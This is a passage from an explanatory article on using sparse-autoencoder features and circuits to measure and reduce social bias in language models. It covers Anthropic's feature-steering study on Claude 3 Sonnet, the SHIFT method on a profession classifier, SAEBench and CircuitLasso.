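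All nine tests added a topic to the text. A researcher trying to remove gender bias could use the same measurements to see what else turning down a gender feature changes in the model's writing. But the measurements describe average changes in the generated text. If a model gives a woman's job application a 6 and an identical one from a man a 7, the bias changes only one token of the output, and a list of average feature activations would probably miss it.

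## Claude 3 Sonnet: 29 features tested against social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first large quantitative test of dictionary features against social bias. It came out five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration and used the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic has since released much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about current chatbots.

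### The features and the tests

The researchers picked 29 features from the dictionary of 34 million, using automatically generated labels. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists them all. Some concern ageism, gender stereotypes, racism, disability, left-wing politics or opposition to abortion. Others are more general, such as agreement, refusal, impartiality and balanced views, and a few have no obvious link to bias, such as Asian food. Making the vectors required no labelled examples, but human judgement was still involved in choosing features by their labels and in the tests' definition of a biased answer.

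For each feature, the researchers added a multiple of its direction to the residual stream at every token, including those in the question. The strengths ranged from −20 to 20, which Anthropic calls an arbitrary range. In its earlier experiments on this model, a strength of 5 meant five times the feature's highest observed activation, and the unit here appears to be the same. Anthropic describes the edit as additive but refers readers for details to its earlier work, where it clamped features instead. The difference matters at a strength of zero, where adding leaves the model unchanged but clamping sets the feature to zero, removing its effect.

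The researchers measured capability with MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They used the nine main categories of BBQ to measure stereotyped answers. They also gave the steered model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, written by language models, to see which political positions it would choose.

Anthropic sampled ten answers to each question and used each option's share of those answers as its probability. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, ten samples will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise, but Anthropic still attributes fluctuations in its curves, especially near zero, to the small samples.

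### The usable range of strengths

For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply beyond that range. PubMedQA results were similar. At a strength of 12, a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" made the model respond to an unfinished sentence about a nurse with a rambling comment about men in elementary teaching.

Anthropic was surprised that such different features had the same limits. One possible reason is that the damage depends mostly on the steering strength rather than the feature's subject. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar in Phi-3 Mini, where amplifying a philosophy feature did as much harm as amplifying a refusal feature. The limits are approximate because Anthropic tried only nine strengths between −20 and 20.

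### Effects on bias and political answers

Anthropic ran the bias tests within the usable range. The table gives the main changes as Anthropic reported them.

| Feature | Strength | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | BBQ gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | BBQ age bias | +13% |
| Multiple perspectives | 0 to 5 | BBQ overall bias | about −3% |
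| Multiple perspectives | 0 to 5 | BBQ age bias | −17% |
| Multiple perspectives | 0 to 5 | BBQ disability bias | −7% |
| Anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

Anthropic reports the political figures in percentage points. A feature for left-wing ideologies reduced anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero, which Anthropic calls a decrease of 25%, although the relative decrease is close to 100%.

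The BBQ figures are probably percentage points too, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Durmus and colleagues plot the category scores on an axis from 0% to 40%, which is consistent with either percentage points or relative reductions. For example, the reported 17% reduction would lower an age bias score of 35% to 18% if it means points, and to 29% if it is relative. If the figures are points and all nine categories count equally, age and disability account for (17 + 7)/9, or about 2.7, of the 3-point fall in the overall score, so the other seven categories hardly changed on average.

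The changes for the two BBQ features also cover different ranges of steering strength. An ordinary model has a strength of zero, but the 10% increase in gender bias is measured from −5 to 5, so it doesn't measure how much turning the feature down from zero would reduce bias.

The features labelled "multiple perspectives" and "neutrality and impartiality" gave the best results. Turning up either tended to lower the bias score in all nine categories, most of all for age, disability and physical appearance. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, while "multiple perspectives" left it about the same. Neither feature is about a particular social group, which suggests that they changed how the model answers questions in general without removing its representations of age or disability.

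The list also contains a second feature for impartiality and a second one for balanced views, each with almost the same label as the first. If labels were good predictors of a feature's effect, the two features in each pair should have worked equally well. Anthropic plots the results for all 29 features but discusses only one from each pair.

### Why "gender bias awareness" raised the bias scores

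The feature's label seems to be part of the problem. The feature is active on passages about which jobs women and men do, such as a remark that most nurses are women. When the researchers prompted the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", it gave six completions at a strength of zero, five with female pronouns and one with "he". At a strength of 5, it gave a single completion with "she", along with an explanation that nursing has historically been a female profession, though many nurses are men. A label such as "gender differences between jobs" would have fit the passages equally well and made this result less surprising.

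Anthropic suggests that the steered model may instead have emphasised gender bias in its responses, and that this raised its bias score. This explanation doesn't fit BBQ well. The score depends only on which of three options the model picks, so a comment about stereotypes doesn't raise it if the model then says the answer can't be determined. If the comment leads the model to pick the stereotyped person, the answer really is biased. The explanation could work if the scoring software misclassified long answers, and reading a sample of them could show whether it did.

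Neither explanation accounts for the larger increase in age bias. The model may have linked the two subjects, so that pushing along this direction also strengthened stereotypes about age. But the feature may simply have made the model guess more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, make this possibility easier to see by rewriting BBQ's score for ambiguous questions as

$$\text{bias score} = c\,(2p - 1)$$

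Here c is the share of ambiguous questions on which the model picks a person instead of "unknown", and p is the share of those picks that follow the stereotype. If the guesses already favour stereotypes, more guessing raises the score, and raises it most in the categories where the guesses favour stereotypes most.

Li and colleagues' figures for an unsteered Qwen2.5-7B model show how this could happen. Its value of 2p − 1 was about 0.35 for age and 0.13 for gender. If the model guessed on ten more questions per hundred, with the same preference for stereotypes, its age score would rise by 3.5 points and its gender score by 1.3. A gender feature could therefore raise age bias more than gender bias even if it had no special link to age. Anthropic's overall BBQ score also rose with this feature, which fits a general increase in guessing, but confirming this would require the value of c for Claude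 at each steering strength.

### Neutrality and the "unknown" answer

The same formula leaves it unclear whether the neutrality feature made the model's guesses less stereotyped or made the model choose "unknown" more often. Choosing "unknown" more often is an improvement on ambiguous questions, where it is correct, but a problem if the model also does it when the text gives the answer.

The table below uses invented numbers for a model that answers 100 ambiguous questions. Each of the three changes halves the bias score.

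| | "Unknown" | Follows stereotype | Goes against it | Bias score | Accuracy on disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Less stereotyped guesses | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.10 | 90% |
| More "unknown" when the answer is missing | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.10 | 90% |
| More "unknown" everywhere | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.10 | 70% |

Anthropic had run into this problem before. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) says the company was pleased that some of its models had a bias score of zero. One of BBQ's developers, who worked at Anthropic, then asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not. The *Claude 3 Model Card* accordingly treats a bias score as reliable only when accuracy on disambiguated questions is high enough.

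Anthropic's steering study reports BBQ accuracy without separating ambiguous from disambiguated questions. A combined figure can hide an increase in "unknown" answers, which raises accuracy on ambiguous questions but lowers it on disambiguated ones. For example, in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step about avoiding bias. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 78.6% to 98.0%, and its bias score fell from 0.46% to 0.03%. But it also answered "unknown" to 26.8% of disambiguated questions, up from 7.1%, and its accuracy on them fell from 89.1% to 71.5%.

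BBQ has equal numbers of the two kinds of question, so GPT-3.5's combined accuracy rose slightly, from 83.9% to 84.7%. That figure and the bias score alone would suggest that the prompt did no harm. If Anthropic's accuracy figure is also combined, the model's steady accuracy when steered with the "multiple perspectives" feature is weak evidence that the feature did no harm.

The slight loss of accuracy with the neutrality feature is more suspicious. If the feature had only made the model decline questions that lack an answer, combined accuracy would have risen. The fall suggests that the model lost more correct answers on disambiguated questions than it gained on ambiguous ones, possibly by choosing "unknown" too often. Comparing the feature's BBQ results with those of the refusal and inability feature, also among the 29, might have helped test this.

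The pattern across categories only loosely fits this explanation. If the model guesses less often in every category, its bias score falls most where it was highest. Anthropic saw the largest reductions for age, disability and physical appearance, and age and physical appearance were among the Qwen model's three highest-scoring categories. But almost any effective method has more room to reduce a high score than a low one.

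To reduce social bias, Li and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between answers labelled stereotyped and non-stereotyped, then subtracted eight times the activation's component along that direction. Subtracting the component once would have removed it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, by an average of 0.143. The score on disambiguated questions, which ignores "unknown" answers, fell in only eight and by an average of 0.020.

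In the six categories checked in detail, the edit changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, but also on 20.8% of disambiguated ones. In the religion category, accuracy on disambiguated questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. The edit evidently made the model decline questions largely regardless of whether the text contained the answer.

The result doesn't carry over to every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same method hardly changed how often the model answered ambiguous questions, but it lowered the bias score on disambiguated questions in all six categories tested. Changes in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the total change in only 17% of the 99 settings that Li and colleagues analysed. The neutrality feature in Claude could therefore have worked by changing how often the model answered or by changing which answers it gave.

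To show whether the feature reduced bias or mostly made the model cautious, Anthropic would need to report accuracy and the share of "unknown" answers at each steering strength, separately for ambiguous and disambiguated questions. It would also need to report p, the share of guesses that follow the stereotype. If p moved towards one half and accuracy on disambiguated questions did not fall, the feature would have reduced the model's preference for stereotyped answers. If p stayed the same and "unknown" answers became more common on both kinds of question, the feature would mostly have made the model cautious.

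Before running the full test, researchers could use gradients to quickly estimate how strongly a small push along the feature's direction raises the score of the "unknown" option, and how strongly it shifts the model from the stereotyped person to the other one. Li and colleagues built new vectors for Qwen from these two gradients. On new question templates, their vector lowered the overall rate of "unknown" answers by 0.5 percentage points, while the labelled vector raised it by 7.1. Their vector also reduced stereotyped choices four times as much as the labelled one. On Llama 3.2 3B, where the labelled vector already had little effect on the rate of "unknown" answers, the new vector no longer reduced stereotyped choices.

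In Anthropic's study, turning up a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality on the issue. But if each question has two options, as this interpretation implies, a model that picks at random would also score 50%. To tell a balanced model from one that picks at random, researchers would have to check whether its answers stay consistent when the wording or order of the options changes.

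### Prompts and political answers

The anti-abortion feature had a larger effect on immigration answers than the feature Anthropic describes as specific to immigration. The second feature's full label covers only the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, which may be part of the reason. That idea also appears in texts that argue against it, so turning the feature up would not necessarily make the model oppose immigration.

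The connection between abortion and immigration is probably not just a fault in the dictionary, because prompts had similar effects. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on each issue, such as one telling the model that it generally opposed abortion, and measured its answers on both. The table compares the range of answers across the five prompts with the effect of moving a feature from −5 to 5.

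| Method | Effect on the same issue | Effect on the other issue |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion prompts | 70 points (12.8% to 83.0%) | 35 points (16.3% to 51.5%) |
| Anti-abortion feature | 50 points | 21.6 points |
| Immigration prompts | 51 points (4.3% to 55.2%) | 22 points (29.6% to 51.9%) |

In each row, the effect on the other issue is 40% to 50% as large as the effect on the intended one. The simplest explanation is that the model learned from its training text that these opinions often go together, as they do in American politics. A cleaner dictionary might not remove this off-target effect, since the model itself appears to use one position to predict the other.

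The effects of prompting were also unpredictable. Telling the model to strongly oppose abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68.1%) than telling it to oppose abortion in general (83.0%). A prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights led to anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 16.3% for a milder version. Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither steering nor prompting is clearly better.

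This comparison covers only political opinions. Durmus and colleagues don't report running BBQ with a prompt that told Claude to be impartial, so the study doesn't show whether the neutrality feature worked better than such a prompt. Anthropic also didn't compare the features with steering vectors built from labelled examples. A dictionary saves the effort of collecting examples of each bias, but training it is expensive, as Anthropic notes.

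### From single features to circuits

Anthropic acknowledges that 29 features are a tiny fraction of the dictionary and that multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. It also suspects that steering the question as well as the answer may have distorted how the model processed the text. This is a particular concern with BBQ, because its questions require tracking who did what. Steering only the answer would test whether distorted processing of the question caused some of the off-target effects.

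Adding a large multiple of a direction may also put the model into states that never occur in normal use. Anthropic proposes rescaling features only where they are already active, or projecting out their directions. These edits come closer to removing a bias than turning up the neutrality feature does, but the study didn't test them. Another proposal is to change one feature only when another is active. For BBQ, this could mean turning up the neutrality feature only when the text lacks the answer, if the dictionary has a feature that reliably detects missing information.

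Anthropic's most ambitious proposal is to study circuits, because the off-target effects suggested that features don't act in isolation. Steering a feature at every token affects everything the later layers use it for. If researchers could trace how information about gender reaches a particular decision, they could edit the features along that route without changing how the model uses gender elsewhere.

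## Gender in a profession classifier: finding a biased circuit and cutting it

Earlier in 2024, Marks and colleagues published a way to trace such circuits in small open models. They tested it on a classifier that was meant to distinguish professors from nurses by their work but had learned to use gender instead. They found the features behind its answers and deleted those unrelated to either profession, which removed almost all of the bias. This is one of the best results from using dictionary features against a social bias, though the task suited the method unusually well.

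### Tracing a circuit

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Marks and colleagues used a dictionary for every attention output, every MLP output and the residual stream after every layer. Pythia-70M also had one for its token embeddings, giving it 19 dictionaries with more than 600,000 features in total.

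They then rewrote each activation as the sum of its features and the reconstruction error. The sum is exact, so the model's output stays the same, but each feature and error is now a separate node that a researcher can edit. Because the errors are nodes too, a circuit also shows how much of a behaviour the dictionaries don't explain.

To find the nodes that matter, the researcher chooses a number m that summarises the model's answer, such as a classifier's score for "nurse". The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the researcher sets its activation a to another value a′ and lets the later layers run:

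$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

The new value, a′, can come from a second text. In their grammar experiments, Marks and colleagues compared pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with m as the preference between "is" and "are". A biography has no such natural partner, so for biographies they set a′ to zero (zero-ablation).

Measuring this exactly for 600,000 features would be far too slow. The quick estimate is the attribution that Templeton and colleagues used on the "Sacramento" sentence, the gradient times the change in activation:

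$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Suppose a feature that responds to "she" has an activation of 2, and the gradient of the "nurse" score with respect to it is 0.3. Setting the feature to zero should then change the score by about 0.3 × (0 − 2) = −0.6.

The estimate treats the effect as linear, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose the score rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and is flat after that. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero, although deleting the feature would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at ten evenly spaced points, here from 0 to 1.8. Five of them lie on the slope, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, which is correct. Marks and colleagues found the quick estimate accurate in most places but too small in the first MLP and the early residual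 stream, so they used integrated gradients throughout.

They summed each feature's effect over all the tokens of a biography, averaged the sums across biographies, and kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. A lower threshold gives a more complete circuit but also more features for someone to read.

The edges of the circuit come from a similar calculation. For an earlier node u and a later node d, the effect of the edge is approximately

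$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u' - u)$$

where the middle term counts only the direct influence of u on d and holds everything between them fixed. If a "she" feature falls by 2, a later "female person" feature changes by half as much, and the score has a gradient of 0.4 with respect to that later feature, the edge has an effect of 0.4 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.4. Edges show how information about gender travels through the layers, but the bias experiment edited only nodes.

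### Checking circuits on grammar

A circuit C is a claim that certain nodes account for a behaviour. To test it, Marks and colleagues replaced every node outside the circuit by its average value over the data and measured what was left of the behaviour:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node replaced by its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full behaviour. Completeness is the same fraction computed for everything except the circuit. It should be close to 0, since otherwise the model has another way of doing the task.

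On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionaries, because it counts an error node, which is a whole vector, the same as a neuron, which is a single number. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, where nodes respond to particular words that differed between the texts used to find the circuit and those used to check it.

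Deleting only a few of the feature circuit's nodes destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a behaviour, but a grammar circuit has only one purpose. A biased classifier's circuit contains both features that should be removed and features that should be kept, and neither score can be used to distinguish them.

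### Male professors and female nurses

Bias in Bios is a public set of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the right answer as well as profession did. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. Its input was the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. The language model's weights never changed.

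The usual labelled steering vector is of little use with such data. If activations are sums of concept directions, the difference in means between the two training groups is roughly

$$(\mathbf{g}_{\text{man}} - \mathbf{g}_{\text{woman}}) + (\mathbf{p}_{\text{professor}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{nurse}})$$

so projecting it out would remove the profession along with the gender. Separating the two terms takes some female professors or male nurses, or a gender vector built from other texts. In a dictionary, however, "she" and "nurse" can be separate entries. Someone reading the entries can tell which is which, even though both predict the training labels perfectly.

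SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) is a debiasing method based on this idea. Marks and colleagues computed the classifier's circuit, using the classifier's loss on the correct answer as m, and found 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. They looked up each feature on Neuronpedia, read the passages that activated it most and the words it promoted, and decided whether it was relevant to the profession.

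One feature was active on nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. Another was active on words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Many others detected gendered pronouns or names. In all, they rejected 55 of the 67 features in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma, and set them to zero. They then retrained the linear classifier on the edited activations, using the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

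### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how accurate the same answers would be if "professor" meant a man and "nurse" a woman, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four the classifier got right least often.

| | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group |
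|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random features deleted | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
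| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced labels | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After retraining, SHIFT did almost as well in Gemma as the oracle, a classifier trained on balanced labels that SHIFT did not use. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect, so the benefit came from the choice of features.

The profession and gender figures together show where the errors were. Let A be the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and D the accuracy on those who don't. Each group makes up half of the test set. When the classifier gets a female professor's job wrong, its answer agrees with her gender, so

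$$P = \frac{A + D}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{A + (1 - D)}{2}$$

where P is profession accuracy and G gender accuracy. Solving for the two unknowns gives A = P + G − ½ and D = P − G + ½. The original Gemma classifier was therefore right about 99.6% of the people who fit the pattern and only 35.8% of those who didn't. After SHIFT and retraining, the figures were about 97% and 93%.

Before retraining, accuracy averaged 77.5% for male professors and female nurses, and 74.5% for female professors and male nurses. The edit had nearly closed the gender gap, but it had made the classifier much worse on the people it used to get right. The worst group was at 50%, which implies that of female professors and male nurses, one group was at about 50% and the other at about 99%. The classifier now seemed to lean towards one profession, which isn't surprising, since Marks and colleagues had fitted it to activations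 that still contained the 43 features.

Retraining corrected the lean without bringing the bias back. This was a fairly demanding test because gender still predicted every training label perfectly, so the new classifier could have relied on any strong gender signal left in the activations. The result doesn't show that the activations contained no gender information, because the gender column measures only whether the answers follow gender.

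The neuron row shows how much the dictionary contributed. Marks and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. This should have been an advantage, but in Gemma the worst group's accuracy fell from 18.2% to 5.6%. The neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to recognise the profession.

The concept bottleneck competes more closely with SHIFT. Someone chooses 20 words associated with the two jobs, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". The program measures how similar each biography's activations are to the model's representation of each word, and a linear classifier uses only those 20 similarities. The method needs no dictionary, circuit or balanced data. In Gemma, it easily beat SHIFT before retraining and came within five points of SHIFT's profession accuracy afterwards. It did considerably worse in Pythia.

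Marks and colleagues measured only one capability, naming the profession. They also didn't compare SHIFT with a prompt, such as asking a chatbot for each person's job, which would avoid the biased training set.

### Where the labels entered

Training the dictionaries required no labels, and the search for the circuit used no gender labels. Marks and colleagues did use profession labels, both to train the classifier and to measure each feature's effect on its answers. Instead of using gender labels, as other methods do, people then judged which features were relevant.

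A reader who had never suspected a gender bias would still have found dozens of features for pronouns and names this way, because the classifier relied on them. Searching a catalogue for "gender" would have required that suspicion. The method therefore partly answers Marks and colleagues' own objection to approaches that require knowing what to look for, although in this experiment they had planted the bias and knew what to expect. They also acknowledge that people may label the same features differently.

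In Gemma, classifiers at many layers did equally well on the training groups, so Marks and colleagues also used the labelled, balanced set to pick the layer where the original classifier generalised worst. They state that they did this to leave the most room for improvement, but a classifier on an ordinary layer would probably have been less biased than the one in the table.

Later work supports that suspicion. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of classifier on professors and nurses. In Gemma 2 2B, it relied mostly on profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender. With a large training batch, the gender signal almost disappeared. They therefore reversed the test on Gemma, deleting profession features to improve gender classification. Only Pythia-70M relied on gender enough to show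 the original effect, in which deleting gender features improves profession classification.

### Automating the choice of features

Reading dozens of features by hand is slow, so Karvonen and colleagues used a language model instead. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five passages that most activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, and had it rate the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Its ratings agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

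The automated version raised profession accuracy to 90% with a single dictionary on one layer of Pythia-70M, using a newer design that keeps only the k largest activations. Standard dictionaries on the embeddings and the first five layers reached 88%. At least for this classifier, tracing gender through the whole model worked no better than removing it at the layer the classifier reads.

The aim of this work was to compare autoencoders, and the test became part of a larger benchmark, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran on more than 200 of them. The test is called spurious correlation removal. It deletes a fixed number of features, usually 20, and computes the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

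$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

By this formula, before retraining, the human-guided deletions would score (76.0 − 67.7)/(95.0 − 67.7), or about 0.30, in Gemma and about 0.86 in Pythia. The benchmark covers four pairs of professions, including surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the spurious signal is whether the review is positive.

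SAEBench trains a second classifier on the spurious label, such as gender, and deletes the features that contribute most to that classifier, instead of having a person or a language model pick the features. This is quick and repeatable, but it needs gender labels, and SHIFT was interesting because it didn't. Anyone with those labels could also balance the training data. A high score shows that a dictionary separates gender from profession, but not that someone could find the gender features without labels.

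The scores are still useful for choosing a dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders scored best. Their training requires small nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. A general "woman" feature in the smallest part therefore has to fire on mothers too, even if the full dictionary has a narrower feature for them. This should reduce absorption, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it did. Most other designs scored worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, probably because gender was split over more of them. Better reconstruction didn't predict a better score. None of these results held in the much smaller Pythia-160M, where the Matryoshka design had no advantage.

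The text used to train a dictionary also matters. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from five biographies, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text, and trained the Pythia-70M dictionaries a little further on it. After deleting features, accuracy on the worst group was 88.5% with these dictionaries, compared with 76.0% with the ordinary ones. The comparison may not be quite fair, because they used labelled balanced data to choose features from their own dictionaries, while their figures for the ordinary dictionaries are identical to those Marks and colleagues got using human judgement. Retraining the classifier reduced the difference to half a percentage point.

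In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues kept only an eighth of each ordinary dictionary. Deleting features then left gender accuracy at 68.2%, and retraining didn't lower it. The features that carried the rest of the gender signal were missing from the smaller dictionaries, so they couldn't be deleted. When the small dictionaries were given extra training on biographies, gender accuracy fell back to 52.2%. A researcher with no balanced data would have had trouble noticing the failure, because a list of gender features from an incomplete dictionary looks much like a list from a complete one.

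### A faster search without a circuit

The search for a circuit needs many gradient calculations, which get slower as models grow. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced it with a statistical fit called CircuitLasso. For the profession task, they averaged each feature's activation over a biography, collected the averages in a vector **z**, and looked for weights **w** that predict the profession y:

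$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \mathcal{L}(y,\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty on the right sets most weights to zero or close to it, much as an autoencoder's sparsity penalty does. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. The search needs only one run over the texts to record the activations, with no gradients through the language model.

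CircuitLasso took 12% to 14% as long as SHIFT, or 12% to 17% when both included retraining. On Gemma 2 9B, which Marks and colleagues had not tested, the search took under two minutes instead of fifteen. These times exclude the human reading of features, which probably takes far longer. The amount of reading hardly changed, because the methods selected 59 and 71 features on this model.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, again in percent.

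| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
| Linear probe on features | 95.0 | 50.5 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

The corrected classifiers all score within about two points of each other, and three of them beat the oracle on the worst group, so their ranking means little. Yin and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy with fewer resources. Their reruns of SHIFT on the two smaller models also came close to the original figures after retraining, which is a useful independent check.

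The linear probe is a small classifier trained on a few dictionary features, with the irrelevant ones set to zero. It is simpler than tracing a circuit but still depends on the dictionary and someone's choice of features. On Pythia-70M it was well behind SHIFT with retraining, scoring 70.0% on the worst group against 89.0%. Like the probe, the concept bottleneck, which needs no dictionary, caught up in larger models. On the worst group, it trailed SHIFT by 21 points in Pythia and about 6 in Gemma 2 2B, but was a point ahead in Gemma 2 9B. Larger models may represent the two professions clearly enough for almost any sensible method to work.

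CircuitLasso used a single layer here, and Yin and colleagues say this did not test a multilayer circuit. A single dictionary also worked in Pythia. Both results suggest that the essential step was sorting readable features into relevant and irrelevant ones, and that tracing the circuit was one way to find features to sort.

When used to find circuits, the statistical shortcut links features that occur together, whether or not the model computes one from the other. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, apparently because the example sentences contained both. This matters for bias because, in a text collection where most nurses are women, the shortcut could draw an edge from "she" to "nurse" even if the model never uses "she" to infer "nurse". Confirming such an edge would require gradients or deletions.

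### Circuits from unlabelled text

SHIFT starts from an existing classifier, but Marks and colleagues also tried to find behaviours automatically, without a task or labels. They ran Pythia-70M on a large text collection and kept the places where it predicted the next token correctly and confidently. They dropped cases where the model could have copied the answer from earlier in the text.

Marks and colleagues then represented each prediction as a vector, such as the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the model's weights. Two predictions with similar gradients probably use the same mechanisms. The team used a standard clustering algorithm to group up to 100,000 predictions by their vectors, then ran the circuit search on each group, with the loss on the correct next token as m. This produced thousands of circuits, which they put online without labelling the features.

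One group consisted of numbered lists where the next number follows, such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Another consisted of places where "to" comes next, as in "asked to". The circuit for each group combined several mechanisms, which the grouping had not revealed. For the lists, one set of features handled counting upwards in general, while others detected narrow patterns such as a repeated word before each number.

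None of the examples that Marks and colleagues describe is a social bias, and their filter makes it hard for one to appear. They kept only predictions with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment, which means a probability of at least 90% or 74%. A model that continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 60% of the time has a clear stereotype, but the filter would drop the example. The prediction must also match the real text, so the filter would keep a confident "she" where the nurse was a woman but drop it where the nurse was a man, which is the case that exposes the bias.

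Even if a stereotype did form its own group, someone would have to recognise it among thousands of unlabelled circuits. A search for bias could instead keep only the places where the model is confident and wrong, or where swapping "he" for "she" changes a later prediction. For the swap, a person would have to choose the attribute but wouldn't have to specify which behaviours it affects.

### Neurons instead of features

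Applying SHIFT directly to neurons would require no dictionary, but Marks and colleagues gave up on a human-guided version because they could interpret almost none of the relevant neurons. Volunteers rated the features with the largest effects on the profession classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the equivalent neurons at 36.0.

That comparison may understate how useful neurons are. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate, including those of the residual stream and the attention outputs. The residual stream's coordinates have no special meaning, so there was little reason to expect them to be interpretable. They also replaced each coordinate's whole activation with its average, which removes the effects of its positive and negative values together. A fairer test would repeat SHIFT with only MLP neurons and treat the two signs separately. If people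 could sort those neurons as reliably as features, this task wouldn't need a sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute to train.

However, a neuron can be interpretable without being useful for changing the model's behaviour. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) looked for stereotypes in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, using sentences that end with a stereotype, its opposite or an unrelated word. In one experiment, D'Souza scored each neuron in GPT-2 by the ratio of its activation on the stereotype to its activation on the other two endings. In another, D'Souza trained a classifier to recognise stereotypes from the outputs of the attention heads and estimated how much each head and neuron contributed to the classifier's accuracy.

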